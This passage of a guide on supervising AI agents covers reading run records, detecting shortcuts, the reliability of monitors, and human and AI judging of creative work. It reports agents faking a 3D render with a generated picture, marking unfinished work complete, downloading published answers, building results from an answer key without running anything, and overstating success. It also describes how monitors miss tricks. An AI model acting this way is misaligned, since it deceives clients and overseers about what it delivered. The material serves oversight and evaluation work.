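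Interviews can reveal habits and reasons that researchers wouldn't think to test in an experiment, but they can't show how many faults a habit lets through. Twelve of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 developers worked for the same company. Park and colleagues' developers knew that researchers were watching, and saw an existing model of supervision before drawing their own, which may have influenced the diagrams. Their accounts of work beyond the 40 minutes relied on memory. None of these studies counted missed faults. The interviews show that developers treat passing tests as proof, but measuring how often that goes wrong requires an experiment like Dissanayake and colleagues'.

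### What people get from the record of a run

Developers want records of what an agent did but don't want to read all of them. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, interviewed 12 people who use coding agents and found that these users distrusted the agents' own summaries. The researchers then built VibeTrace, which draws a run as a branching diagram of actions, with failed ones in red. In a test, 20 people each answered five questions about recorded runs using the diagram and five using ordinary text logs. They got 95% right with the diagram, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the logs, taking 100 seconds.

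Those questions, such as where an error occurred, had right answers. When eight experienced users tried VibeTrace on open-ended tasks, they followed only part of the run, usually by starting from the conversation with the agent, finding the relevant part of the diagram and opening the details there.

One user learned from the diagram why a web page was missing. It marked three failures in red. One was harmless, and the other two happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. Another user asked for a meal-suggestion app and got one in the wrong visual style. No step had failed, so nothing was marked in red. The user noticed the problem in the finished app, then used the diagram to go back to the step just before the agent started building and told it to agree on the style first. This kept the earlier decisions about what the app should do.

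A record can also make wrong work more convincing. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that looks things up on the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the second, people rejected 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the comparison is rough because each format came with different questions. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable. In the third, a new interface that spelled out requirements and assumptions helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before.

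A list of assumptions is still worth requesting. In the first study, people asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Six times, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only half of the people noticed. A note that the price was estimated would at least have shown the others what to check.

### How far this carries over to design

Dissanayake and colleagues could count misses because they had planted the defects. A researcher can't plant dullness in a film and be sure it is there, so the 39% is weak evidence of how many faults a design reviewer would catch. Many faults in screens and films are also in plain view, which may make them easier to catch than a mistake in a refund calculation.

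Other design faults stay hidden until someone tries the right case. When professional designers inspected agents' screen designs for *FigmaEval* (2026), the faults they found included large empty areas, pictures covering text, and layouts that overflowed when the content was long. A page for the museum's collection can look fine with a five-word caption. Like the refund test, trying the longest of the forty captions in the same space can expose a hidden fault. It shows whether the text fits, which isn't a matter of taste.

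For many other faults, even experts disagree about what they have seen. In *Role of context in usability evaluations* (2012), four researchers watched the same four recordings of usability tests. All four detected 41% of the severe problems, and another 22% were detected by only one researcher. When only one reviewer reports a problem, the others may have missed it, or it may be a matter of preference. In *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025), up to 14% of the problems that a human inspector reported were false alarms. Some were requests for features that the inspector wanted but users didn't need.

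People may also change their standards while reviewing work. Several participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study revised what they wanted after seeing the agent's results. This is often reasonable in design, where a client learns from a draft. But a reviewer can also excuse a fault by changing the standard, as Anthropic's evaluator did in its early runs.

### A procedure for checking

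Where participants failed suggests three steps for a reviewer. Each step addresses a particular way of missing a defect, but nobody has tested the three together.

Before opening the work, the reviewer writes down the fault it is most likely to have. The description needs to be specific enough to show where to look, such as "the interviews run on after the speaker has made the point" rather than "something may be wrong with the pacing". The agent's past mistakes and the requirements its own tests don't cover are good sources of likely faults.

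Next, the reviewer chooses something to look at that would be different if the fault were present. If good work and faulty work would look the same, as with the cancelled charge, the check can't help. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the middle of a film drags (the numbers here are invented). Half-watching it once would pass 95% of good films and 90% of slow ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault only to 29%. A closer check might also pass 95% of good films but only 10% of slow ones. After a pass, the chance that the film drags is then

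(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04, or 4%.

Finally, the reviewer writes down what they saw before deciding whether it is acceptable. In five of the missed cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realise what it meant. Comparing a written observation with the expected one makes this mistake less likely. Writing the observation down also helps when people disagree about taste, because they can argue about whether nine seconds of nodding is too long without also arguing about whether it happened.

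### Checking the club-fair video

When an agent delivers a three-minute film of a university's club fair and reports that it has checked the result, a reviewer can learn almost nothing from that report about whether the middle of the film drags. *Timeline-Bench* (2026), which compares agents' edits with professional ones, suggests checking pacing and choice of shots first. The agents handled explicit requirements reliably, but they cut only 0.72 times as often as the professionals, and shot selection came up in 29% of the comparisons they lost. They checked their output in at least 86% of runs, but only 5.5% of their fixes concerned pacing, story or choice of shots. They also claimed success for 95.5% of the edits that failed a test.

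The supervisor writes down "interviews run on" as the most likely fault, then plays the last few seconds of each interview and the start of the next shot several times with the sound on. Watching the film once through might not reveal the fault, since a viewer can lose interest without noticing when. The professional editors in *Micro-Edits* (2026) also relied on repeated listening to judge rhythm.

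*Cassette-Editor* (2026), a study of agents that edit on a video timeline, reports two more faults. Some clips became separated from the words they belonged to, and some titles used fonts that lacked the requested characters. The supervisor checks the exported film for both, because a title can be spelled correctly on the timeline and still appear wrong on screen.

| Suspected fault | What the supervisor looks at | What they see | Decision |
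|---|---|---|---|
| An interview runs on | The end of each interview, replayed with sound | One speaker finishes at 1:22, and the shot holds until 1:31 | Make a second version that cuts at 1:24 |
| The pictures don't match the words | The shot on screen when the narrator mentions signing up | Students queueing for food | Move the sign-up clip |
| A title has a missing letter | The exported title of every club with an accent in its name | "Club Français", complete | Leave it |

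The supervisor thinks the nine seconds are too long, but the client might find them warm, since the speaker is smiling. Two people who haven't seen the film can watch both versions, without knowing which is newer, and say which they prefer. If they prefer the longer one, the shot stays.

If they prefer the shorter one, the supervisor makes the change and plays the same moment again. The rest of the film now starts seven seconds earlier, so the narration over the next few shots needs another check.

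The supervisor then adds "Interviews run on" to the brief for the next film. Naming a likely fault can prevent it, at least if the fault is technical. In a Cassette-Editor test with weakened editing rules, the agent completed 10 of 12 dissolves correctly when the request mentioned that spare footage was short, and none of 12 when it didn't. The supervisor also keeps the check on the list for later reviews, even if the next film passes.

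## Detecting shortcuts

Some faults are hard to find because the agent has covered them with something convincing. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance commissions, and people compare the results with a paid professional's work. In one project, a client who wanted to redesign a bathroom supplied a scanned plan, photos and measurements, and asked for a floor plan with dimensions, furniture layouts and photorealistic renders. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model, so the client could expect it to show the room in the model.

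According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was a malformed shape with bare surfaces. The picture alone gave no reason to object, but anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen that the picture couldn't have come from it. The client would have found out eventually, for example by asking to see the room from the doorway or with different tiles.

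The Center had built an automated judge to open the agent's files and decide whether a client would accept the work. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. The Center attributes the difference to agents still being poor at operating professional software, since a judge that can't reliably open a 3D project won't inspect the geometry. That would explain the judge's mistake about the bathroom, but the Center doesn't report how many of its other mistakes had the same cause.

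### Telling a shortcut from an honest failure

If the agent had delivered the malformed model with a note that the modelling had gone wrong, that would have been an honest failure, not a shortcut. Calling the model complete would have presented unfinished work as finished. Passing off a generated picture as a render goes further, because it fakes the evidence the client uses to judge the work. The same picture would have been harmless if labelled "concept image, not made from the model".

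*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) shows how alike hacking and failing can look from outside. In three scripted examples, an agent has to match six customer orders to delivery records and sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In each example, the agent scores 100% but has only three orders right.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Orders actually right | Score after undoing the suspect step |
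|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six, made mistakes in three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Finished three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Finished three and took the other three off the list | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The top row is an honest failure, the middle row is unfinished work presented as finished, and the bottom row is an exploit of the way the score is calculated. Kezendirane counts the middle and bottom rows as manipulation. The last column shows how to tell them from the honest failure. Restoring the missing orders, or clearing the marks that had no work behind them, lowers the score, while the honest failure has nothing to undo.

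The agents' own reports would not have helped, because the honest agent overstated its accuracy, while the agent that had shortened its list wrote a report that was literally true.

Suppose an agent building a website reports that every page is finished. The supervisor can check this by restoring any pages that have disappeared from the plan since the start and counting again. If some of those pages are unfinished, the report was inflated, but the count doesn't show why, since an agent may drop a page out of confusion. If the failure was honest, the agent may need clearer instructions or more time. If the agent took a shortcut, the supervisor should also recheck work that it has already reported as finished.

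### How often agents try shortcuts

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, looked for shortcuts in AI agents' work on 20 long software projects, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack. They estimated that each project would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, while the agents had limits of 2 to 10 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and agent software attempted every project five times, for a total of 1,300 runs, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

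An AI judge then read each run's trajectory, submitted files and test results, and gave the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues used these scores to define three tiers.

| Tier | What it counts | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The agent took at least one step towards a shortcut, such as reading a solution file (a score of 0.3 or more). | 179 (13.8%) |
| Delivered | The work it handed in contained a deliberate way around the tests (0.85 or more). | 132 (10.2%) |
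| Successful | The agent delivered a shortcut and the work passed. | 0 |

The 13.8% figure for reward hacking in the paper's summary counts attempts. It includes the 132 runs in which the agent delivered a shortcut and 47 in which it did something suspicious but handed in work without a clear shortcut.

The zero doesn't rule out successful shortcuts. A run counts as one only if the judge detected the shortcut and the tests didn't, so a run that got past both would count as an honest success. Desai and colleagues call their rates lower bounds for a similar reason, since the judge can only find shortcuts that leave a trace. The judge may also have flagged some honest runs, which would make the rates too high. Few clients will have tests as strong as those in the study, because Desai and colleagues had agents look for ways to cheat before releasing the projects and closed 12 that the agents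 found.

GPT-5.5 delivered shortcuts in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. A supervisor can't assume that one model's rate will be close to another's, or that these rates apply to the newer models that have since replaced all three.

Shortcut attempts also used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs of the same project. A run that finishes a difficult job unusually quickly is therefore worth a closer look, although it may just have gone well.

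Most failures did not involve reward hacking. Desai and colleagues sorted 526 failed runs from ten of the projects and found it in 15.4%, counting every run with any sign of cheating. In 73%, the code didn't work or the agent ran out of time. In another 7.6%, the agent stopped too early, as when one submitted its work as final with 778 of 780 tests passing. In 4%, the agent's own checks were too weak. One agent reported 34,212 passes and no failures, but the official tests included cases that its own checks had wrongly accepted.

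Similarly, 562 of the 771 unsuccessful video-editing runs in *Timeline-Bench* met every explicit requirement and failed only because the film wasn't good enough. A supervisor who suspected a shortcut whenever a film was disappointing would usually be wrong.

### Why the lower of two scores should count

Some SWE-Marathon projects, including the Slack copy, must have a usable interface. For these, ordinary software tests check, for example, whether messages arrive in the right order. A separate AI agent then opens the program in a browser and tries to sign up, find a channel and write a message. The final score is the lower of the two results.

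One Slack copy passed its back-end tests, but users could never get past the registration window. If it had scored 100 for function and 0 for the interface, the average would have been 50, which suggests a partly usable program. Taking the lower score gives 0, which is more accurate because users couldn't get in. Anthropic's evaluator caught the opposite problem in its music program, where some features looked fine on the screen but had no working code.

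Averaging the two scores also lets an agent raise its grade by putting all its effort into the easier half and neglecting the other, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder spent every hour on speed. If the grade is the lower of the two scores, the agent can raise it only by improving the weaker half.

However, the lower score is a poor measure of progress. A chat program with perfect messaging and a broken registration window gets the same 0 as an empty folder. To distinguish between unsuccessful runs, Desai and colleagues averaged the two parts, but they warn against treating that average as a measure of success. They found that runs caught cheating could still have a high average. The museum could use the average to track progress on its website and the lower score to decide whether the site can open. The lower score suits essential requirements, such as a working ticket page that visitors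 can find. It would be too strict for matters of taste, where the museum might accept a plainer home page in return for a beautiful collection.

### Where to look for evidence

Opening the source file exposed the bathroom render, but other shortcuts leave their traces elsewhere.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The finished artifact, such as a picture or web page | Whether the work looks right and people can use it | How the agent made it |
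| The source files, such as a 3D project or editing timeline | Whether there is real, editable work behind the picture | Where the content came from |
| The trajectory | What the agent tried, and in what order | Anything that happened outside the record |
| Logs that the agent can't alter | Which files it opened, what it downloaded and what went into the score | Whether permitted actions served the brief |

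*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to identify which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent worked this out from the records, while another downloaded the published answers and put them in the required format. Both got full marks. Nothing in the second agent's file showed where the answers had come from, but a log of its downloads would. Similarly, a log could show that an "original" illustration for the museum came from somebody else's website.

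Logs can also miss shortcuts. In another case, an agent had to write a program for marking mathematics answers and use it to report how well a particular AI model solved some problems. The agent built the results from the answer key without running the model. Its actions looked innocent because it wrote only the files it was supposed to write. Only the contents of those files and the history of the agent's edits revealed the shortcut.

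The evidence also has to cover the later part of the run, even if reviews of the first half were clean. Zheng and colleagues studied 456 human-labelled runs, of which 314 contained reward hacking. This isn't a typical rate, because they drew the runs from more than 31,000 and some agents had been prompted to cheat. The first attempt at hacking typically came after a period of legitimate work, 60% of the way through the run, which would be six hours into a ten-hour website project.

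Some shortcuts are easier to prevent than to detect. Zheng and colleagues estimate that running the tests in a separate environment that the agent can't reach would remove most opportunities to read hidden answers or tamper with the scoring. This wouldn't help when the tests accept bad work. A supervisor can show the agent the criteria, which help it correct its own mistakes, but keep the specific checks private. For example, the agent should know that every caption must match the museum's documents, but not which ten captions the supervisor will compare.

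### Why tests of monitors disagree

Reading the record of a long run takes a person hours, so a supervisor may want a monitor, an AI model that reads the record and flags likely shortcuts. In published tests, monitors look anywhere from useless to quite good.

The worst result comes from BenchShield, in which Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, trajectory and final score for each run in a sample of 40 and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The model was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones, so a flag was evidence that a run was honest. A result that far below chance suggests that something about these runs misled the model, and other samples might not mislead it.

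Zheng and colleagues' own system did far better using the host computer's records of what the agent accessed and what went into the score. It reached a verdict in 126 of 144 cases and was right in 96% of those, or in 84% of all cases if the 18 without a verdict count as failures. It never certified a run with a deliberate exploit as clean. The difference between 36% and 96% doesn't measure the value of the records alone, because these were different runs from the 40, and many were replays of known exploits or of a correct solution.

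Monitors that read the record of a run did better in two other studies. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench from the records of agents doing machine-learning research. The best monitor they tested, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the commands that made up a shortcut in the average run, and 70% of its flags were correct. In Kezendirane's main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 runs with attempted manipulation and wrongly flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures.

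| | Zheng and colleagues (trajectory only) | Li and colleagues | Kezendirane |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's task | Decide whether a run contains reward hacking | Find the commands responsible | Separate manipulation from honest failure |
| The runs | 40 runs from 26 tasks | 169 research runs, all with shortcuts | 60 short runs of one task |
| Source of the labels | People with access to more evidence than the monitor had | 128 shortcuts that the researchers inserted and 41 natural ones that people confirmed | A replay of each run, with the suspect steps undone |

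The labels probably explain much of the disagreement. The people who labelled Zheng and colleagues' runs could consult the test code and the scoring records, so the evidence for some labels may not have been in the text the monitor read. In HackBench, by contrast, every shortcut is a command somewhere in the record. Kezendirane's monitors could read a complete log of the agent's actions, which the host computer kept and the agent couldn't edit.

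The monitors also had different jobs. HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't measure how often Claude Opus 5 would wrongly flag an honest agent. But it is demanding because a typical run has 264 commands and only one of them is part of a shortcut, whereas Kezendirane's runs had at most 30 actions. Kezendirane's monitor had only 14 runs to catch, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 84%.

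The choice of monitor mattered too. On the same runs, a much smaller model either caught 4 of the 14 and flagged none of the 35 honest failures, or caught 13 and flagged 20 honest failures, depending on its instructions. Rewriting the instructions only traded missed cases for false alarms. The best monitor was a simple program that used no AI model and had two rules, one for each known trick. It caught all 14 and wrongly flagged one honest failure.

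Neither the rules nor Gemini caught an unfamiliar trick. In 25 further runs, the agent raised its score by completing extra orders that nobody had asked for. Gemini flagged none of these runs, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. It usually described the extra orders accurately but treated the run as incomplete work. The smaller model flagged all 25, but its stated reason was wrong: it said that the agent had removed orders, when the agent had added them.

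A supervisor should read the monitor's description of what the agent did as well as its verdict. For example, the monitor may give a low suspicion score to "The agent added six pages about local history", but a supervisor who knows that the museum asked for a searchable collection can see that the agent's work doesn't match the request.

### How many flags are right

How far to trust a flag depends on how common shortcuts are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of runs with shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones (invented figures). If 13.8% of runs contain shortcuts, as in SWE-Marathon's attempted tier, the share of flags that are right is

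(0.138 × 0.80) / (0.138 × 0.80 + 0.862 × 0.05) ≈ 0.72, or 72%.

If only 2% of runs contain shortcuts, the same monitor is right about 25% of the time.

| Runs with shortcuts, per 1,000 | Shortcuts caught | Honest runs wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 110 | 43 | 72% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |

The monitor is just as good in the second row, but it has many more honest runs to flag by mistake. The same thing happens when a supervisor changes agents. If agents delivered shortcuts at the rates found in SWE-Marathon, about 85% of this monitor's flags would be right for GPT-5.5 and about 7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

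When shortcuts are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more shortcuts. Suppose 2% of runs take shortcuts. If a monitor caught all of them but also flagged 5% of honest runs, 29% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 80% of them but flagged 1% of honest runs, 62% of its flags would be correct.

Even a monitor whose flags are usually wrong can save a lot of work if a flag leads to an inspection rather than an immediate rejection. If opening the source files takes five minutes, checking the 65 flagged runs in the second row takes about five and a half hours and finds up to 16 shortcuts. Checking all 1,000 runs takes 83 hours and finds at most four more. A museum with only one website to check wouldn't save time this way, so it should open the files.

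A monitor's score becomes less useful when developers train agents against it, because the agents can learn to keep the score low while still taking shortcuts.

### A checklist for websites, videos and 3D models

Each inspection below tests the work in a way that the agent's own demonstration didn't, such as from another angle, on another screen or with different data.

For websites, *WebUIProof* (2026) has an agent fill in forms, click and navigate, because a minimal page can "look okay" without working. *ReLook* (2025) gives no reward during training if a page fails to produce a valid screenshot, however plausible its code. This catches pages that don't render, but not buttons that do nothing. *UI2Code^N* (2025) considers whether a page matches the design only because the code fixes every element at an exact position, which could break the layout on another screen. The system trained in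 that study didn't rely on this shortcut, but checking for it is quick.

*BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 223 projects in the 3D modelling program Blender. An evaluating agent opens each submitted project and renders eight new views without repairing anything, and a project without its Blender file scores zero. Of the 2,651 criteria, 58.2% require inspecting the scene itself and not just pictures of it. In these tests, agents often built geometry that looked right from only one viewpoint. However, one rule could let a fake through, because the judge of visual quality goes by the submitted picture when it conflicts with the new views. In a case like the bathroom, the supervisor should treat that conflict as the main finding.

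Some rows in the table, such as those on prices and on editable video projects, apply the same idea to cases these studies didn't test.

| Work | Possible shortcut | Inspection that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Buttons or forms that do nothing | Submit each form and confirm that the information arrives. |
| Website | A layout that fits only one screen | Change the width of the window, enlarge the text and try the longest caption. |
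| Website | Prices that look live but aren't | Change a price in the museum's data and reload the page. |
| Website | Easy extra pages in place of difficult ones | Compare the finished pages with the list in the original brief. |
| Video | Repeated, frozen or silent stretches that fill the time | Watch the whole film with sound, and use software to search for repeated frames. |
| Video | Footage from somewhere other than the client's clips | Match every shot to a source clip. |
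| Video | An "editable" project that holds only the finished film | Open the project and move one cut. |
| 3D model | A picture that didn't come from the model | Render the model from the same viewpoint and compare the two. |
| 3D model | Objects that look right from only one side | Render them from behind, from above and from the side. |
| 3D model | A room that doesn't match the plan | Measure the walls and doors in the file. |

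A failed inspection doesn't prove that the agent took a shortcut, because the brief may allow what the inspection found. A client who wants a single still image of a 3D room may not care that the sofa has no back. The missing back is a fault if the client expects to walk around the room, whatever the agent intended.

The inspections need testing too. *Timeline-Bench* tested its own checks by damaging real edits, each in one way, such as muting the sound, freezing the picture or changing the order of the scenes, and confirming that the checks rejected the damaged versions. A supervisor can do the same with a copy of the club-fair video. If the reviewer or the software passes a copy with ten frozen seconds in the middle, its approval of the original is weak evidence that the original is sound.

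## Judging the finished work

An agent can avoid every shortcut and still deliver a film nobody wants to watch. So once the supervisor knows that the work is what it appears to be, someone has to judge whether it is good enough. A wrong verdict will mislead the supervisor in everything that relies on it. If the judges reject a good film, the supervisor will search the trajectory for a mistake the agent never made, and training on the verdict will discourage decisions that worked.

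### Scores, comparisons and acceptance

Judges can give the work a score, compare it with another version, or decide whether a client would accept it. The answers can conflict.

Work can score well and still be unusable. In a study published in October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and building interactive data tools. Each model received about as much background as a new employee and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

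The models may have met the easier criteria, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that about two thirds of the work is done. When asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information for the chart to communicate effectively, while Epoch AI's own designer drew a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

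Hong published newer results in November, again based on work graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the employee standard.

Judges who compare two versions don't have to agree on a scale, but the winner may still be poor. For LH-Bench, an expert compared pairs of web interfaces that agents had built from the same design, and also rated their quality. Gupta and Chandwani report that only 60% of the winners reached the expert's pass mark.

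Asking whether a client would accept the work comes closest to the decision the supervisor has to make, but it measures progress poorly, as does the lower of two scores.

| Question for the judge | What the answer helps with | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How good is it, out of 100? | Finding weak areas and tracking progress | Whether the remaining faults make the work unusable |
| Which version is better? | Choosing between versions, especially on matters of taste | Whether either version is good enough |
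| Would a client accept it? | Deciding whether to deliver the work | How close rejected work came |

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether clients would accept agents' creative work, and it included the bathroom project with the faked render. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and audio production. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

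Each project consists of the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work the professional delivered. An agent gets the brief and the files. Evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and rate it as unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable, or acceptable and better than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is rated acceptable or better.

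Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to a single overall judgement with a written reason. They told evaluators to judge the work as a reasonable client would, regardless of their own taste, and to forgive an agent's minor omissions if the professional's work had similar ones. Three people judged each project independently, and the majority decided. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because the agents' faults were often obvious.

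The researchers rechecked every acceptance. They also reviewed 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. With a sample that small, evaluators could still have been wrong about up to 5.8% of projects, more than twice the best agent's score at launch. In its benchmark directory, Epoch AI labels its *Remote Labor Index* entry "Not enough info". Outsiders can examine only 10 of the projects. The other 230 are private so that models can't be trained on them.

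#### How much the evaluators agreed

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a client would accept an agent's work. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they rejected nearly everything. Suppose two judges each accept 4% of the work at random (an invented figure, though the real one must also have been low). The chance that they agree is

(0.04 × 0.04) + (0.96 × 0.96) ≈ 0.923, or 92.3%.

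Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the judges close:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.944 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.27.

Evaluators also compared pairs of agents' work, picking a winner or calling a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, and chance would give about 33%, so the same correction for chance gives roughly 0.35. Comparing work may therefore have been no less reliable than deciding whether to accept it. In most disagreements, one evaluator picked a winner and the other called a tie. Two evaluators picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

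A supervisor who reads that judges agreed 94% of the time should ask what share of the work they accepted. If they accepted about 40%, they would agree by chance only 52% of the time, so 94% would be strong evidence of a shared standard. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents improve, because the faults will be harder to find.

#### What went wrong at launch

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons from about 400 evaluations. One piece of work could have several kinds of fault.

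| Fault | Share of agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made from basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | A file that is empty or won't open |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, describes a jewellery project with several of these faults. The client supplied a picture of a ring and wanted the diamond recut. The agent ignored the picture and delivered images of two new rings, which didn't match each other. Agents' few successes on the index included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts, which they could mostly create from scratch.

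### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

The best agent at launch, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety published scores for three newer models. In its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic gave scores for that model, its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
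| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5 earlier scored 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, that score covered only 218 of 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

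Better models account for only part of the increase. At launch, an agent's work on a project cost $2.34 on average, and some agents had a default time limit of one hour. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project ($150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run).

The agents also ran in a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the project and a separate critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief as a demanding client would. The worker then revises until the critic approves or the money runs out. The Center reports that this improved the work, but doesn't say by how much. Like Anthropic's separate evaluator, the loop addresses agents' tendency to overrate their own output.

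The Center also found that agents did no worse on longer projects, contrary to the assumption behind METR's time horizons. In the mid-2026 results, success stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's hours increased. Agents still couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a game in real time, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a two-hour design job needs less careful judging than a twenty-hour one.

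### When an AI judge replaces people

Human evaluation is slow, so the Center tested whether the automated judge mentioned earlier could replace it. The Center adjusted a single cut-off until the judge accepted about as much of four older agents' work as people had. It then kept that cut-off and used the judge to assess two newer models.

| Agents | People accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
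| Four older agents combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, people had rejected at least (17.9 − 6.25) / 17.9 = 65% of the projects it accepted. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 56%.

The judge did much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order. The newer models were well ahead of the others, which made the ranking easier, but the judge is still useful for tracking which agents are improving.

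With the cut-off, the judge accepted the right amount of the older agents' work, but not necessarily for the right reasons. An empty file is easy to reject, but judging a more polished project may require turning a 3D model around, playing a game to the second level or moving a clip on an editing timeline. As with the bathroom, a judge that can't operate the software can see only the pictures the agent chose to export.

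The worker-critic loop may have added to the problem, though nobody has tested this. The worker has already fixed the faults that an AI critic can detect before the final judge sees the work, so the remaining faults are disproportionately ones that another AI will also miss.

A supervisor can check whether an AI judge uses the source files by asking it for a fact that appears only in them, such as how many separate objects a 3D scene contains. If the judge gets this wrong, the supervisor should have a person open the file.

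#### Wrong about single runs, right about averages

Gupta and Chandwani compared AI judges with an expert who made 135 comparisons between pairs of web interfaces, without knowing which agents had built them or how the AI judges had scored them. On single runs, the expert's judgements and the AI scores agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished pages and 0.06 for the process. The expert looked only at the pages, so the low agreement on process is less surprising. The low agreement on the pages is more worrying because the AI judge and the expert were assessing the same thing.

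The expert and the AI judge largely agreed about which agents were better. The expert preferred Codex's pages in 56.8% of its comparisons, Claude Code's in 55.1% and Gemini CLI's in 31.1%. The AI judge also put Gemini CLI last, but it scored Claude Code somewhat above Codex, while the expert's preferences showed no meaningful difference between the two.

Averaging many unreliable verdicts can give the right answer, because random errors cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the better of two agents' pages only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Over 101 independent comparisons, the better agent wins the majority about 84% of the time, and over 401 it does so about 98% of the time.

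A shared bias doesn't cancel in this way. On the LH-Bench courses, experts preferred Codex and Gemini CLI equally often, each winning 34.2% of its comparisons. The AI judge gave Gemini CLI 47.8% and Codex 33.1%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy. More comparisons would only make the judge's preference for Gemini CLI look more certain.

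These results support using an AI judge to choose between agents after many projects, if the difference between the agents is large, but not to accept or reject a particular museum's website.

#### Models that prefer their own work

In Epoch AI's November study, models also preferred their own output to better work by people. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this bias and could make it worse.

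A judge from a different company may avoid the most direct form of the problem, but it can still share the project agent's preferences or miss the same faults. A person should therefore check some of its verdicts, including some acceptances.

### Passing tests and being ready to use

Automatic tests don't depend on a reviewer's taste, but they can also pass work that a client would send back. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that the projects could use as they were.

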